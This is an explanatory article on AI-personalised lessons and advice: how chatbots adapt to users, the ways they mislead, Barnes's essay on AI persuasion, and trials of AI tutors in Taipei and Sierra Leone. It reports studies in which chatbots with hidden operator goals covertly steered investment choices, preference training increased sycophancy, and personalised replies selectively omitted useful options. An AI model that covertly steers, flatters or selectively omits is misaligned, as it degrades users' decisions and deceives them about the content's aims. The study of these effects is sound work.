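# Personalised AI content that teaches skills or shapes opinions, and how it can mislead

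## What personalised AI content is and how it can mislead

Personalised AI content is material that an AI system writes for one person, using what it has stored or can infer about them. It can include lessons, practice problems, advice and arguments. People have long adapted messages to their listeners, and advertisers have long adapted them to groups. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it cheap to adapt them to a single reader. The marketing researcher Jacob Teeny, in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), speaks of "the industrialization of influence".

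Suppose a 29-year-old with a steady job, a credit-card balance and no savings asks a chatbot for a course on personal finance. The chatbot writes ten lessons that only she will take, based on her salary and rent. It sets and marks exercises, and at the end it advises her on where to put the $200 she can spare each month.

A person may well learn more from personalised AI content than from a library book. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) found that chatbots could durably correct financial misconceptions when their designers told them to. Replies pitched below a person's financial sophistication seemed less credible and were much less effective at correcting misconceptions, which is a good argument for tailoring. But chatbots told only to discuss a misconception did no better than the person's own reflection, and undirected conversations could entrench the error.

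### How a system adapts to one person

Personalisation means changing an AI system's output based on information the system has or infers about one user. Developers have four common ways of doing this, and one product may combine them.

The simplest way to personalise a chatbot is to put a profile of the user in the prompt. Before the user's messages, the chatbot receives a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator that the user normally does not see. An operator can add a few lines about the user's age, job and debts, and later replies will draw on them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, note that deployed systems typically personalise this way. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had a model turn each participant's answers to a long questionnaire into a short written persona, which they put in the system prompt.

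Software can also personalise content using past conversations, without a questionnaire. In another arm of the same experiment, the software summarised each day's chats overnight and added the summary to the next day's prompt. The finance student might mention an overdraft on Tuesday and see it in an exercise on Thursday.

Further training on preferences changes the model itself. Post-training is the additional training that shapes how a language model behaves after it has learned from a large amount of text. Much of it relies on a reward model, a second model trained to score replies. Raters choose between two replies to the same request, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices. In the standard version, which Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)),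 where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Developers then train the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, or generate several replies and keep the best. The formula doesn't include accuracy, so if raters prefer a cheerful but inaccurate lesson on credit cards to a correct one, the cheerful lesson scores higher.

Kirk and colleagues tested how much it helps to train a model on a person's own ratings. They brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier and had them talk to four unlabelled models. After one reply from each, people picked the model trained on their own past ratings in 31.8% of trials, the model trained on everybody's pooled ratings in 28.5%, a generic model in 22.0%, and a model with a profile in its prompt in 17.7%. Most of the gain over the generic model came from training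 on human ratings in general rather than on the person's own. The profile prompt did worse than no personalisation, largely because it led to shorter replies. The trained models were small, and the ranking may not hold for the leading commercial systems. Training also increased sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

The remaining method changes the order of the material and can leave the wording unchanged. Tutoring software keeps an estimate of what the learner has mastered, called a knowledge state, and uses it to choose the next item. For example, a student who gets compound interest wrong twice sees it again before moving on to pensions.

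### Four ways the course can go wrong

The plainest way personalised AI content can mislead is by stating something false. A lesson may give the wrong limit for a pension account or miscalculate the interest on a loan. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reported research in which major AI models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. That rate depends as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the models, so it may not hold for a beginner's course.

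A course can also mislead through selective presentation, which means including true statements that favour one side and leaving out those that favour the other. Omission is hard to measure because somebody has to decide what belonged in the answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, paired 50 personas with 100 open-ended requests for advice. For each request, they pooled everything the models had recommended to anyone, about 20 options, and marked the ones that would be useful to each persona. Then they counted how many of those useful options a personalised reply contained. Across 13 models, user profiles and retrieved memories worsened the omission of useful options by 41.7% on average. Users want tailored advice to leave some options out, and a reply with all 20 would be a poor one, but it is worrying when a reply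 omits options that would have suited the person.

Personalised lessons can also mislead a student about her own ability. She solves every exercise with a hint, the chatbot congratulates her, and she concludes that she can now compare two mortgages. Only a test taken without AI would show whether she can. Proofreading the lessons would not help, since they may be accurate even if her belief about herself is false. Her satisfaction is probably a poor guide too. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (McCreadie, 2025) reports a laboratory study in which 64 participants seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice they received and were more satisfied with an extroverted adviser that gave worse advice. The study measured reactions to advice, not skill, so it applies here only by analogy.

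Finally, the system may adapt to a goal that is not the user's. For example, the operator may earn a commission on one of the funds. Covert steering slants content towards a conclusion without telling the user, whereas overt persuasion is a conversation meant to change the user's mind on a stated topic. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested covert steering of investment choices in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, as part of a set of experiments with 10,101 people. Participants believed they were testing an investment platform. They split a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a stable fund and a risky one, talked with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to favour one of the two, and then split the money again. A control group instead turned over cards that also favoured one fund.

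The chatbots changed more people's preferred fund than the cards did, and led more people to stake a small bonus on their choice. One version was instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another had the hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive or invent misinformation, and the two did not differ significantly on these measures. This suggests that a chatbot with a hidden goal can sway people without instructions to lie. Because the cards were slanted too, the comparison measures only what conversation adds to slanted text and so understates the full effect of the slant. The results also varied by subject. In a parallel task on food supplements, the chatbot without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

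### A course with one reader

Thousands of people read the same textbook page. Reviewers see it before publication, teachers complain about it afterwards, and one reader's correction reaches everyone in the next edition. The finance course has none of these checks. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that humans do not review the vast number of conversations between people and AI systems, and that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. Each of the course's ten lessons might pass inspection even if together they strongly favour one product.

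Comparing a personalised course with a friend's reveals little about whether either is slanted. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, observe that a language model can give every user a different narrative on the same topic. A difference between two courses may therefore come from tailoring, slant or chance. Chance is a real possibility in financial advice, since a University of Georgia study reported by Peat (2026) in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* found that chatbots gave inconsistent advice.

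Selective presentation is the hardest problem to detect when each person sees only their own content. Wang and colleagues could see what was missing because they could compare answers for 50 personas, but the student has only one answer. Teeny gives the example of a politician with hundreds of statements on record, from which an AI tool shows each voter only the one that suits that voter. Every voter could check the quotation and find it genuine. A chatbot's operator has all the conversations and could look for such patterns, but may also be the party whose goal is in question.

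### Teaching, rational persuasion and manipulation

Content can influence people without being at fault, and a finance course is supposed to change what they know or do. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could in principle resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rationally persuasive output is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to do the same by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Both definitions depend on likely effects, so applying them doesn't require deciding whether a language model can intend anything.

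They also separate process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation harms the process of deciding even when the decision turns out well. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still end badly, as when sound arguments about nutrition persuade someone to serve a child a meal that contains an allergen nobody knew about. (European law sets a different test for prohibited manipulation, tied to significant harm.)

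Teaching does not quite fit this scheme, because it aims to give learners a lasting ability that they can use to question the teacher's own recommendations. A lesson on fund fees has taught something if the student can afterwards compare two funds without help, including the one the chatbot recommended.

Personalised content can fall into either category. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation, and regard choosing reasons that matter to the listener as part of arguing well. For example, someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break. But knowing that a listener is anxious also makes fearmongering more effective.

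Their example of a mixed case is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about her body. One can tell the evidence from the shaming. The finance course is a harder case. The student's profile records that her parents retired poor and that she fears the same. Her lesson on pensions opens with accurate figures on poverty in old age, but leaves out that paying off her credit card first would probably help her more. Every sentence is true, the evidence is relevant, and the fear is reasonable. Jones and Bergen list the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

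The later definition in the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues helps somewhat, because it requires rational persuasion to have transparent goals. One test is whether the lesson would still influence the student if she could read her profile and the operator's instructions. If the operator sells pensions, the lesson might well lose its influence, and "manipulation" seems the right word. If the operator has no stake and the model produced the opening most likely to hold her attention, it remains unclear whether the lesson is manipulative.

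### Barnes's argument about time and trust

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes wrote *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay that draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, when there was little evidence on the subject. Barnes first notes that ordinary persuasion seems weak. Canvassing and propaganda have small measured effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Friends and spouses probably matter far more, though good data are scarce. On this view, persuasion is limited mainly by personal interaction time, which no campaign can afford to buy. An AI system with only ordinary eloquence could therefore have a large effect if people spent enough hours with it.

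Barnes argues that training favours persuasive systems. With $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats and ask them afterwards what they believe, whereas checking whether an explanation is correct takes an expert. Even a company that doesn't want a persuasive product will, if it trains on naive customer feedback, reward replies that tell people what they want to hear and confirm their misconceptions.

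Users would come to trust an assistant that proves reliable on everyday matters they can check, and then rely on it for things they can't check, such as summaries of the news. In the essay's pessimistic scenario, AI tutors spread because they raise test scores, and some governments then optimise them to instil an ideology.

Barnes also gives reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, programmes such as the CIA's MKUltra achieved little, and faked photographs have long existed without doing great damage. People may not believe what they say right after a chat, so their statements are a poor training signal. Worries about declining public reasoning have often proved exaggerated.

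In the essay, Barnes estimated the chances that different persuasive technologies would be possible at least a year before AI capable of long-horizon strategic planning, given roughly $100 million of effort on top of general progress. Barnes gave a 15% chance to "highly competent persuasion", meaning AI with an even chance of getting a person who knows it may be lying to trust it above other sources for the next few days. Barnes gave 30% each to a companion with the influence of a charismatic, opinionated partner and to an assistant that users allow to filter their information. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers".

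The premise about hours has held up. Among the participants Kirk and colleagues brought back, daily use of language models rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025. There is less evidence about how those hours affect people. In a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. They felt closer to it with each session, with no detectable difference between chatbots that had a profile, a memory or neither. That fits an argument based on time better than one based on tailoring. But every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial had no control group for the increase in closeness, and feeling closer to a chatbot does not mean that it has changed someone's opinions.

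### How to read the experiments

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the AI course or to something else. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, including in motivation and knowledge, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the course.

People do not always use what they receive. Suppose 500 students get access to the course and 500 do not, and only 200 of the first group ever open it. The intent-to-treat effect compares all 500 given access, including the 300 who never opened the course, with the 500 who were not. If the 200 gained half a standard deviation (SD) from the course and the rest gained nothing, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 SD. Comparing only the 200 with the control group would mistake the effect of their keenness for an effect of the course. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only the 992 people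 who completed their five-day trial, out of 1,107 who had finished the first session. Dropout did not differ detectably between the groups, so comparing them is fairly safe, but the results describe people willing to come back five days in a row.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out scores are. Dividing an effect by the SD lets readers compare results from different tests, such as a finance quiz and a mathematics exam. If exam scores have an SD of 12 points, an effect of 0.25 SD is 3 points. If scores also follow a bell curve and everyone gains equally, that effect moves a student from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 60th. The same gain takes someone from the 10th percentile to the 15th, or from the 90th to the 94th. The groups still overlap heavily. A student picked at random from the course would outscore one picked at random from the control group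 about 57% of the time.

Akbulut and colleagues report that closeness rose by 0.19 SD per session, but their SD is the variation left after the statistical model accounts for stable differences between people. Dividing by this SD, which is smaller than the SD of the raw scores, makes the effect look larger, so their 0.19 is not comparable with 0.19 SD on an exam.

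## A Python course in Taipei that chose each student's next problem

Between January and June 2025, about a thousand high-school students in Taipei took an online Python programming course. They all watched the same video lectures and could ask the same chatbot for help. For half of them, software personalised the order of the practice problems according to how each student was doing, while the other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students with personalised sequences did better on a handwritten exam.

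The course had the narrow aim of teaching students to read and write short programs on their own, and its designers tested this with an unaided exam.

### Mastery learning and productive struggle

The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom described mastery learning in 1968. Students move on only when they have mastered the current topic, and slow learners get more practice instead of a lower mark. Chung and colleagues connect this with the psychologist John Carroll's view that aptitude is more about how long people need to learn something than whether they can.

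Productive struggle is time spent on problems that are hard enough to make a student think but not too hard to solve. Copying a solution doesn't count, and neither does doing a tenth easy exercise. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, says the aim is to keep students between boredom and frustration, in what educators call the "zone of proximal development".

No single lesson can do this for a whole class. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* that a teacher has to aim at roughly the 33rd percentile and often still can't reach the students who are struggling most. A chatbot answers each student individually, but only the questions the student thinks to ask, and beginners often don't know what they are missing. A chatbot that gives answers away can also remove the struggle altogether. The Taipei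 team therefore left the chatbot much as it was and worked on the choice of problems.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

To apply mastery learning automatically, software has to estimate what the student knows. The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the early 1990s. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* describes an early version. The tutor contained several hundred programming rules and solved each exercise step by step along with the student. Whenever a step required a rule, the tutor updated the probability that the student had learned it.

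The standard method treats a skill as either learned or not learned. It starts with L, the probability that the student has already learned the skill, and uses three other numbers. The slip rate S is the chance that a student who has learned the skill gets a problem wrong anyway. The guess rate G is the chance that a student who hasn't learned it gets the problem right. The learning rate T is the chance that such a student learns the skill from one round of practice. The update formulas, as *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) gives them, are:

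- After a correct answer: new L = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
- After a wrong answer: new L = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]
- Then, in both cases, the learning step: final L = new L + (1 − new L)T

Suppose the software estimates a 0.30 chance that a student has mastered loops, with a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. She answers correctly. Either she knew the skill and didn't slip (0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27), or she didn't know it and guessed (0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14). Her chance of mastery is therefore 0.27/0.41, or 0.66. The learning step adds 15% of the remaining 0.34, which brings the estimate to 0.71. If she had answered wrongly, the estimate would have dropped to 0.03/0.59, or 0.05, and the learning step would then have raised it to 0.19.

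*Learning meets Assessment* (2018) explains that tutoring systems use this estimate to decide when a student can go on to the next problem set. Chung and colleagues simulated the method with a threshold of 0.95. The student in the example would reach 0.93 after two correct answers and 0.99 after three.

*Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) notes that the standard method uses the same slip, guess and learning rates for everybody and treats all problems on a skill as equally hard. A system that has to choose between an easy and a hard problem on the same skill also needs a way to account for difficulty.

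### Why right-or-wrong marks were too coarse

Students on the Taipei platform could submit a program as often as they liked but had to solve each problem before seeing the next, so everyone's final answer was correct. With the numbers in the example, every student would count as having mastered the topic after three problems.

First attempts were no more informative, because nearly all of them failed, often through syntax errors such as a missing colon. If the software recorded only wrong answers, the estimate in the example would settle at about 0.17. Part of the problem is that the Taipei platform judged whole programs, whereas the older programming tutor judged each step and so got many results from one exercise.

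The number of attempts is more informative, but some students resubmit after every trivial edit. The team had a language model read each student's successive submissions and count only those that changed the program's logic, approach or function. For example, adding a check that an internet address has four parts counted, but adding spaces around a symbol did not. The number of meaningful attempts explained 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the number of all attempts.

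A language model also rated each student's conversations with the chatbot from 1 to 10, giving high ratings for asking what a variable stands for and low ratings for pressing for the answer.

Neither signal separates a student's skill from the help she received very well. A student who gets a good hint needs fewer attempts, so the software may overestimate what she can do alone.

### Writing and checking the problems

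The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write the practice problems. Software retrieved relevant passages from lecture slides, earlier practice problems and past exams, and added them to the prompt along with the concept to practise and the difficulty level. For each coding problem, the model also wrote a sample solution and tests that a correct program should pass.

One of the medium problems gives students a faulty program that should swap the first and last ages in a list. It copies the last age over the first, then copies the first position to the end. By then the original first age is gone, so both ends of the list show the same number. To fix it, a student has to trace the program line by line.

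A script checked whether each problem's question, solution and tests agreed. When they didn't, Claude, a model from Anthropic, used the error messages to revise the problem until it passed. The script could catch a solution that crashed or failed its tests, but not a solution and tests that misread the question in the same way. Three teaching assistants and three members of the research team therefore read every problem that had passed and checked its accuracy and wording.

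The finished bank held about 500 problems. Each of the ten modules had ten problems at each of four difficulty levels, plus ten spares. Students could report faults during the course, and the team replied within 12 hours. Chung and colleagues don't say how many problems the six reviewers corrected or how many faults students reported, so it's unclear how many errors reached learners or whether the script would have been enough without the reviewers.

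### A chatbot that withholds answers

The chatbot also ran on GPT-4o. It received the current problem and the solution with every question, so that its hints would be accurate. The team instructed it not to give direct answers or complete code, and to give hints only after the student had made some effort. In one exchange, a student who had to test whether a number is odd got a hint about remainders and soon asked for the answer. The chatbot asked what the student had tried. The platform also blocked copying and pasting.

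The team also randomly assigned students to one of three chatbot teaching styles. The chatbot encouraged discovery for some students, favoured structured drill for others, and acted as a study partner for the rest. The styles made no detectable difference to exam scores or engagement.

### How the software chose a difficulty level

The software's knowledge state for a student in a given module had three parts: a starting level, a ceiling and a learning speed. It measured skill by effort, meaning the number of meaningful attempts the student would need on a standard problem, so a lower number meant more skill. The ceiling on mastery was the lowest number she would ever reach. Each solved problem reduced the effort according to the formula

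new effort = lowest effort + (old effort − lowest effort) × e^(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty))

where difficulty runs from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. Take a student who needs six attempts at the start and would need two at best, with a learning speed of 0.2. An easy problem brings her from 6 to about 5.1, and a very hard one to about 3.7. In this formula harder problems always teach more, however lost the student may be. The team wrote it by hand to match patterns in data from an earlier pilot course.

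Nobody can observe these three numbers directly, so the software estimated them with a particle filter, which keeps a list of candidate profiles and assigns each a probability. The candidates came from earlier students. After every problem, the software calculated how likely the student's number of attempts would be under each profile, multiplied that by the profile's current probability, and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

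Suppose the software considers two student profiles equally likely. Both start at six attempts and level off at two, but the fast learner has a speed of 0.5 and the slow learner has a speed of 0.1. On an easy first problem, the formulas predict an average of 3.8 meaningful attempts for the fast learner and 5.0 for the slow one. The probability that the student is a fast learner rises from 50% to about 66% if she needs only two attempts, and falls to about 27% if she needs eight. One problem therefore gives little information about her learning speed, and a typical module had only 15 problems.

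A good first guess therefore matters. The team trained a model to tell fast learners from slow ones using their earlier work, including meaningful attempts and the ratings of their chats. Given one fast and one slow learner, the model scored the fast one higher 72% of the time, compared with 64% without signals from language models.

The paper's title mentions reinforcement learning, which means choosing actions to maximise a score that the designers define. Here the score rewarded problems at the level the designers thought right for the student's current skill, and did not include exam results. A student who still had more than 60% of her gap to close should get easy problems, and the level should rise when 60%, 40% and 20% remained. Each problem scored one point, minus a quarter of a point for every level it was above or below the intended one. For each of the four levels, the software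 simulated 50 possible futures, each ten problems long, and assigned the level with the best average score. It repeated this process after every problem.

The software mainly personalises pace. Every student starts with the whole gap remaining, whatever her level, and after that only her learning speed and the problems themselves determine how much is left. If the software knew her speed exactly, it could write out the sequence in advance. At the slowest speed the formulas allow, it would assign five easy problems, two medium and two hard, then very hard ones from the tenth onward. At the fastest, it would assign one easy and one medium problem before the very hard ones. The software uses her starting level and ceiling to interpret her attempts. Its estimate also can't record that a student understands one concept in a module but not another.

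In simulations, the more elaborate parts of the system seemed to add little. On the designers' own score, where 1 is perfect, the full system averaged 0.942. A version that left the language-model signals out of its first guess scored 0.935, and one that looked only one problem ahead scored 0.931. A version of Bayesian knowledge tracing scored 0.673 and kept slow learners on easy problems throughout, and the fixed sequence scored 0.578. The simulated students learned according to the team's own formulas, which favours the system built on them. The trial in Taipei compared the full system only with the fixed sequence, so it can't show whether reading the chats and code edits was worth the effort.

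### The trial

The team ran the course in ten high schools, eight public and two private, with the Taipei city government and the American Institute in Taiwan. Students who completed the homework and passed the exam earned a certificate they could use in college applications. The team randomly assigned 523 of the 1,047 participants to the adaptive group and 524 to the fixed group. Everyone had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module.

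Students took a two-hour exam on paper, without devices. They judged whether statements about Python were true or false, worked out what short programs would print, and wrote two programs. Outside graders marked the papers.

Among the 770 students in the main analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.156 SD higher than the fixed group, or 0.150 SD higher after adjustment for background and school. A difference of this size would move a student from the 50th percentile of the fixed group to about the 56th. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.30 SD.

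In raw marks, the fixed group averaged 31.8 out of 100 and the adaptive group averaged 3.6 points more. These scores are low for students who had just spent months on practice problems and had eventually solved every one. Part of the reason must be that writing code by hand, as the test required, is harder than writing it on a computer that reports errors. Even so, a student who judged her ability by her homework record could easily have overestimated what she could do alone.

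Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). The difference between the two groups fell slightly short of conventional statistical significance. The gain also looked larger in less selective schools, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Earlier trials of adaptive sequencing gave mixed results. Chung and colleagues list about 30 comparisons, and many of the positive ones compared the adaptive system with random order or added other help such as teacher training. Two mathematics trials of Bayesian knowledge tracing, with 73 and 69 pupils, found no significant benefit over non-adaptive orders. But neither trial could have reliably detected an effect as small as the one in Taipei, because with so few pupils, chance alone typically shifts the difference between groups by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

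### The students left out of the analysis

The main analysis excludes 277 of the participants. Ninety-four had no score because they had dropped out or missed the exam. Graders or proctors had flagged another 29 for cheating, all in one classroom where students had misunderstood the instructions. The team had committed to both exclusions before the trial.

The remaining 154 were final-year students, whose course started early and ran faster because they were about to graduate. Because of technical delays, adaptive sequencing began a month into their course, about halfway through. The team dropped them because the system had little chance to help them.

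That's a sensible reason to exclude them, but these students had also been randomly assigned, and an intent-to-treat analysis would normally keep them. Including them lowers the effect to 0.116 SD, a figure Chung and colleagues also report, and it is no longer significant at the 5% level. The smaller figure better describes what happened when schools tried to run the system, including the delays, while the larger one better describes its effect where it ran as intended. The team had also planned to report on a group of university students, but similar delays kept the system from reaching them reliably.

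Lopsided dropout is a lesser worry. The exclusions took out 26.7% of the fixed group and 26.2% of the adaptive group.

### What carried the gain

Students in both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but those in the adaptive group spent longer on each one and made more attempts. The Hechinger Report puts the difference in time at about three minutes per problem. The adaptive group practised for roughly an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less in the fixed group. Their chats with the tutor also earned higher ratings.

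Chung and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the exam gain was associated with extra effort. They estimated how much the adaptive sequence raised time on the platform and how strongly that time predicted exam scores among otherwise similar students, then multiplied the two. This gave about 0.19 SD for time, and a separate calculation for attempts gave about 0.15 SD. The remaining gain was close to zero in both cases, so on these estimates extra effort accounts for essentially all of the improvement.

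However, the team did not randomly assign students to work longer. Keen students probably practise more and also do better in exams for other reasons, which would make practice time look more effective than it is. The team calculated that a moderate hidden correlation of this kind (0.3) would reduce the estimated role of effort to zero.

A bigger complication is that the adaptive group got harder problems on average, and harder problems take longer whether or not a student feels engaged. Chung and colleagues describe the extra time and attempts as engagement. In the system's formulas, a very hard problem takes the same student four times as many meaningful attempts as an easy one. The paper doesn't report how much harder the adaptive group's problems were in the trial. In the simulations, the average difficulty was 2.7 out of 3 for the adaptive sequence and 0.8 for the fixed one, whose first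 nine of 15 problems were easy.

The team used its pilot course to argue that harder problems alone could not explain the gain. Some pilot students had received problems of random difficulty, and average difficulty had no significant effect on their exam scores. But this analysis covered only 28 students, and its best estimate was a gain of 0.42 SD for each extra level of difficulty. If that estimate were right, a difference of about a third of a level would account for the whole effect in Taipei. A better argument against difficulty as the full explanation is that harder problems in the pilot seemed to help mostly students who already knew some Python, whereas in the main trial the beginners gained. Still, 28 students are too few to settle the question.

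The trial had no third group working through a fixed sequence as hard as the average adaptive one. It therefore supports only the conclusion that the adaptive sequence got students to practise longer on harder problems, without completing fewer of them, and that they learned somewhat more. Chung and colleagues write that the gain required no extra instruction time, which is true of the lectures, but the students spent more time on their own practice.

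### "Six to nine months of schooling"

Chung and colleagues write that, by some estimates, a gain of 0.15 SD equals six to nine months of additional schooling. That would be a remarkably large gain from changing the order of homework in a five-month course.

The conversion relies on *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019), a World Bank working paper meant to make SDs understandable to finance ministers and parents. Evans and Yuan compared the reading scores of adults with different amounts of schooling. In the five low- and middle-income countries they studied, one more year of school went with 0.15 to 0.21 SD better reading. They put the figure at about 0.2 SD in the United States and 0.3 SD in Finland. Chung and colleagues took these two richer countries as the better match for Taiwan. Dividing the course's effect of 0.15 SD by 0.3 and by 0.2 gives a range of half to three-quarters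 of a year.

The arithmetic is right, but a tenth of an SD in those surveys has no fixed relation to a tenth of an SD in Taipei. Reading improves slowly over twelve years of school, while a beginner in Python can learn to write a working program in weeks. The SD in the surveys also reflects differences across a whole adult population, whereas the one in Taipei reflects differences among volunteers who had just taken the same course. Evans and Yuan describe their figures as illustrations rather than causal estimates.

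If 3.6 marks equalled six months of study at the course's own pace, the whole five-month course would have raised scores by only 3 marks out of 100. The fixed group averaged 31.8. Many of these students had programmed before, so not all of that came from the course, but it would be odd if only 3 marks did. If the course raised scores by 20 marks, the adaptive sequence added the equivalent of a little under one extra month of study.

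The researchers were more careful in interviews. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate", and Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that the gain is hard to map precisely onto months. The effects of other educational programmes are a better yardstick. Evans and Yuan cite a review of randomised trials that found a median effect on learning of 0.07 SD. Those trials took place in very different schools, but the Taipei course's 0.15 SD looks respectable beside that figure, particularly since the comparison group had the same lectures and AI tutor.

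### What one exam leaves unmeasured

The exam, written by hand from the instructor's material and results from earlier terms, suited the course closely. The problem generator drew on the same course's slides and past exams. One of the very hard practice problems asks students to divide jobs among machines and report when the last one finishes. The longest exam question asks how late a series of jobs will be if done in a given order. This resemblance doesn't make the comparison unfair, because both groups practised from the same bank, but it means the gain was on familiar kinds of problems.

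It is unknown whether the students could also plan a larger program, learn a second programming language faster, find a fault in somebody else's code or program well with an AI assistant, as many of them will probably do. The exam was a good test of unaided skill because students took it without such tools, but for the same reason it couldn't test whether they had learned to use them critically.

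The results may not carry over to other students. Those in the trial had chosen to take a course that could help them get into college, and many had highly educated parents, according to The Hechinger Report. A pupil who is behind in a compulsory subject may give up when given harder problems. The trial also doesn't show what the AI tutor contributed, because nobody took the course without it.

The students sat the exam within two weeks of the last module. The trial included no later test, so nobody knows how much of the 3.6-mark advantage remained by the autumn.

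## Classroom trials in which AI tutors raised or lowered learning

Every student in the Taipei course had the same chatbot, so that trial couldn't show whether the chatbot helped. Other researchers have compared classes with and without an AI tutor, with conflicting results. In Sierra Leone, maths classes that used Google's Gemini gained about a quarter of a standard deviation more than classes that didn't. At the University of Maryland, students whose instructors offered an AI tutor got final grades more than a third of a standard deviation lower than other students did.

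### Gemini in half the maths lessons

Google and Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for learners who are far behind, ran the Sierra Leone trial from October to December 2025 (*Teaching with Gemini*, LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026). In 12 government-supported schools, they randomly chose half of 48 maths classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini feature designed to lead students towards an answer instead of supplying it. The other classes kept their usual lessons.

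Teachers led the sessions, set the aim of each lesson and wrote the opening prompts for students to type. Students worked in pairs at one tablet or computer, one typing while the other took notes, and the whole class then discussed the material. The researchers asked for two of these lessons out of four each week for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all, but the classes averaged about 15 hours.

An outside firm wrote and scored the maths tests given before and after the trial. The intent-to-treat effect was a gain of 0.258 SD (p = 0.029). If Gemini made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, because the researchers assigned whole classes. Students in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so 48 classes give much less information than the same students would if assigned individually.

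Students who scored higher on the first test gained more. The effect grew by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD that a student's first score was above average. On that estimate, a student who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and a student who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The researchers suspect that weak reading, little experience with computers and low motivation limited some students' gains.

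Differences between teachers are unlikely to explain the overall gain, because teachers in both groups attended the same training and many taught both kinds of class. But the Gemini classes also got tablets or computers, prepared questions, pair work and a closing discussion. Some of the gain might have appeared if pairs of students had followed the same routine with ordinary practice software. The trial tested all of these elements together, and its designers say the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

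Gemini appears from the chat records to have mostly behaved as intended. According to another Gemini model's classification, it asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. The same analysis found that students were seeking direct answers in 5% of conversations, weighted by length. Google's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), says that solution-seeking questions fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. An overall figure of 5% seems too low to fit that decline unless the two analyses counted different things.

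### Who took both tests

The headline figure of 1,763 students includes everyone who took at least one of the two tests. Most of the analysis uses the 1,423 who took both. Of the 1,547 students who took the first test, 124 (8%) missed the second. Another 214 joined the classes after the first test.

Dropout on this scale would matter most if different kinds of students left the two groups. In the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of randomised trials in economics, the research team reported that attrition was not correlated with treatment. The entry does not give dropout figures for each group.

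*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 0.33 SD in science after four weeks in a trial of the AI tutor Medly in English schools. However, 31% of the students never took the final test, including 33% of the control group and 28% of the Medly group. The reported gain is too high if the missing control students were mostly strong, and too low if they were mostly weak. Harrison and colleagues call their result preliminary, partly for this reason.

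### Up to 2.5 years in eight weeks

Google's announcement equates the gain in Sierra Leone with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress. The calculation works like the one for the Taipei course, but uses Evans and Yuan's lower figures for a year's learning in low- and middle-income countries. The same gain would equal less than a year using their figure for Finland, because a given gain converts to more years where students learn less in an ordinary school year.

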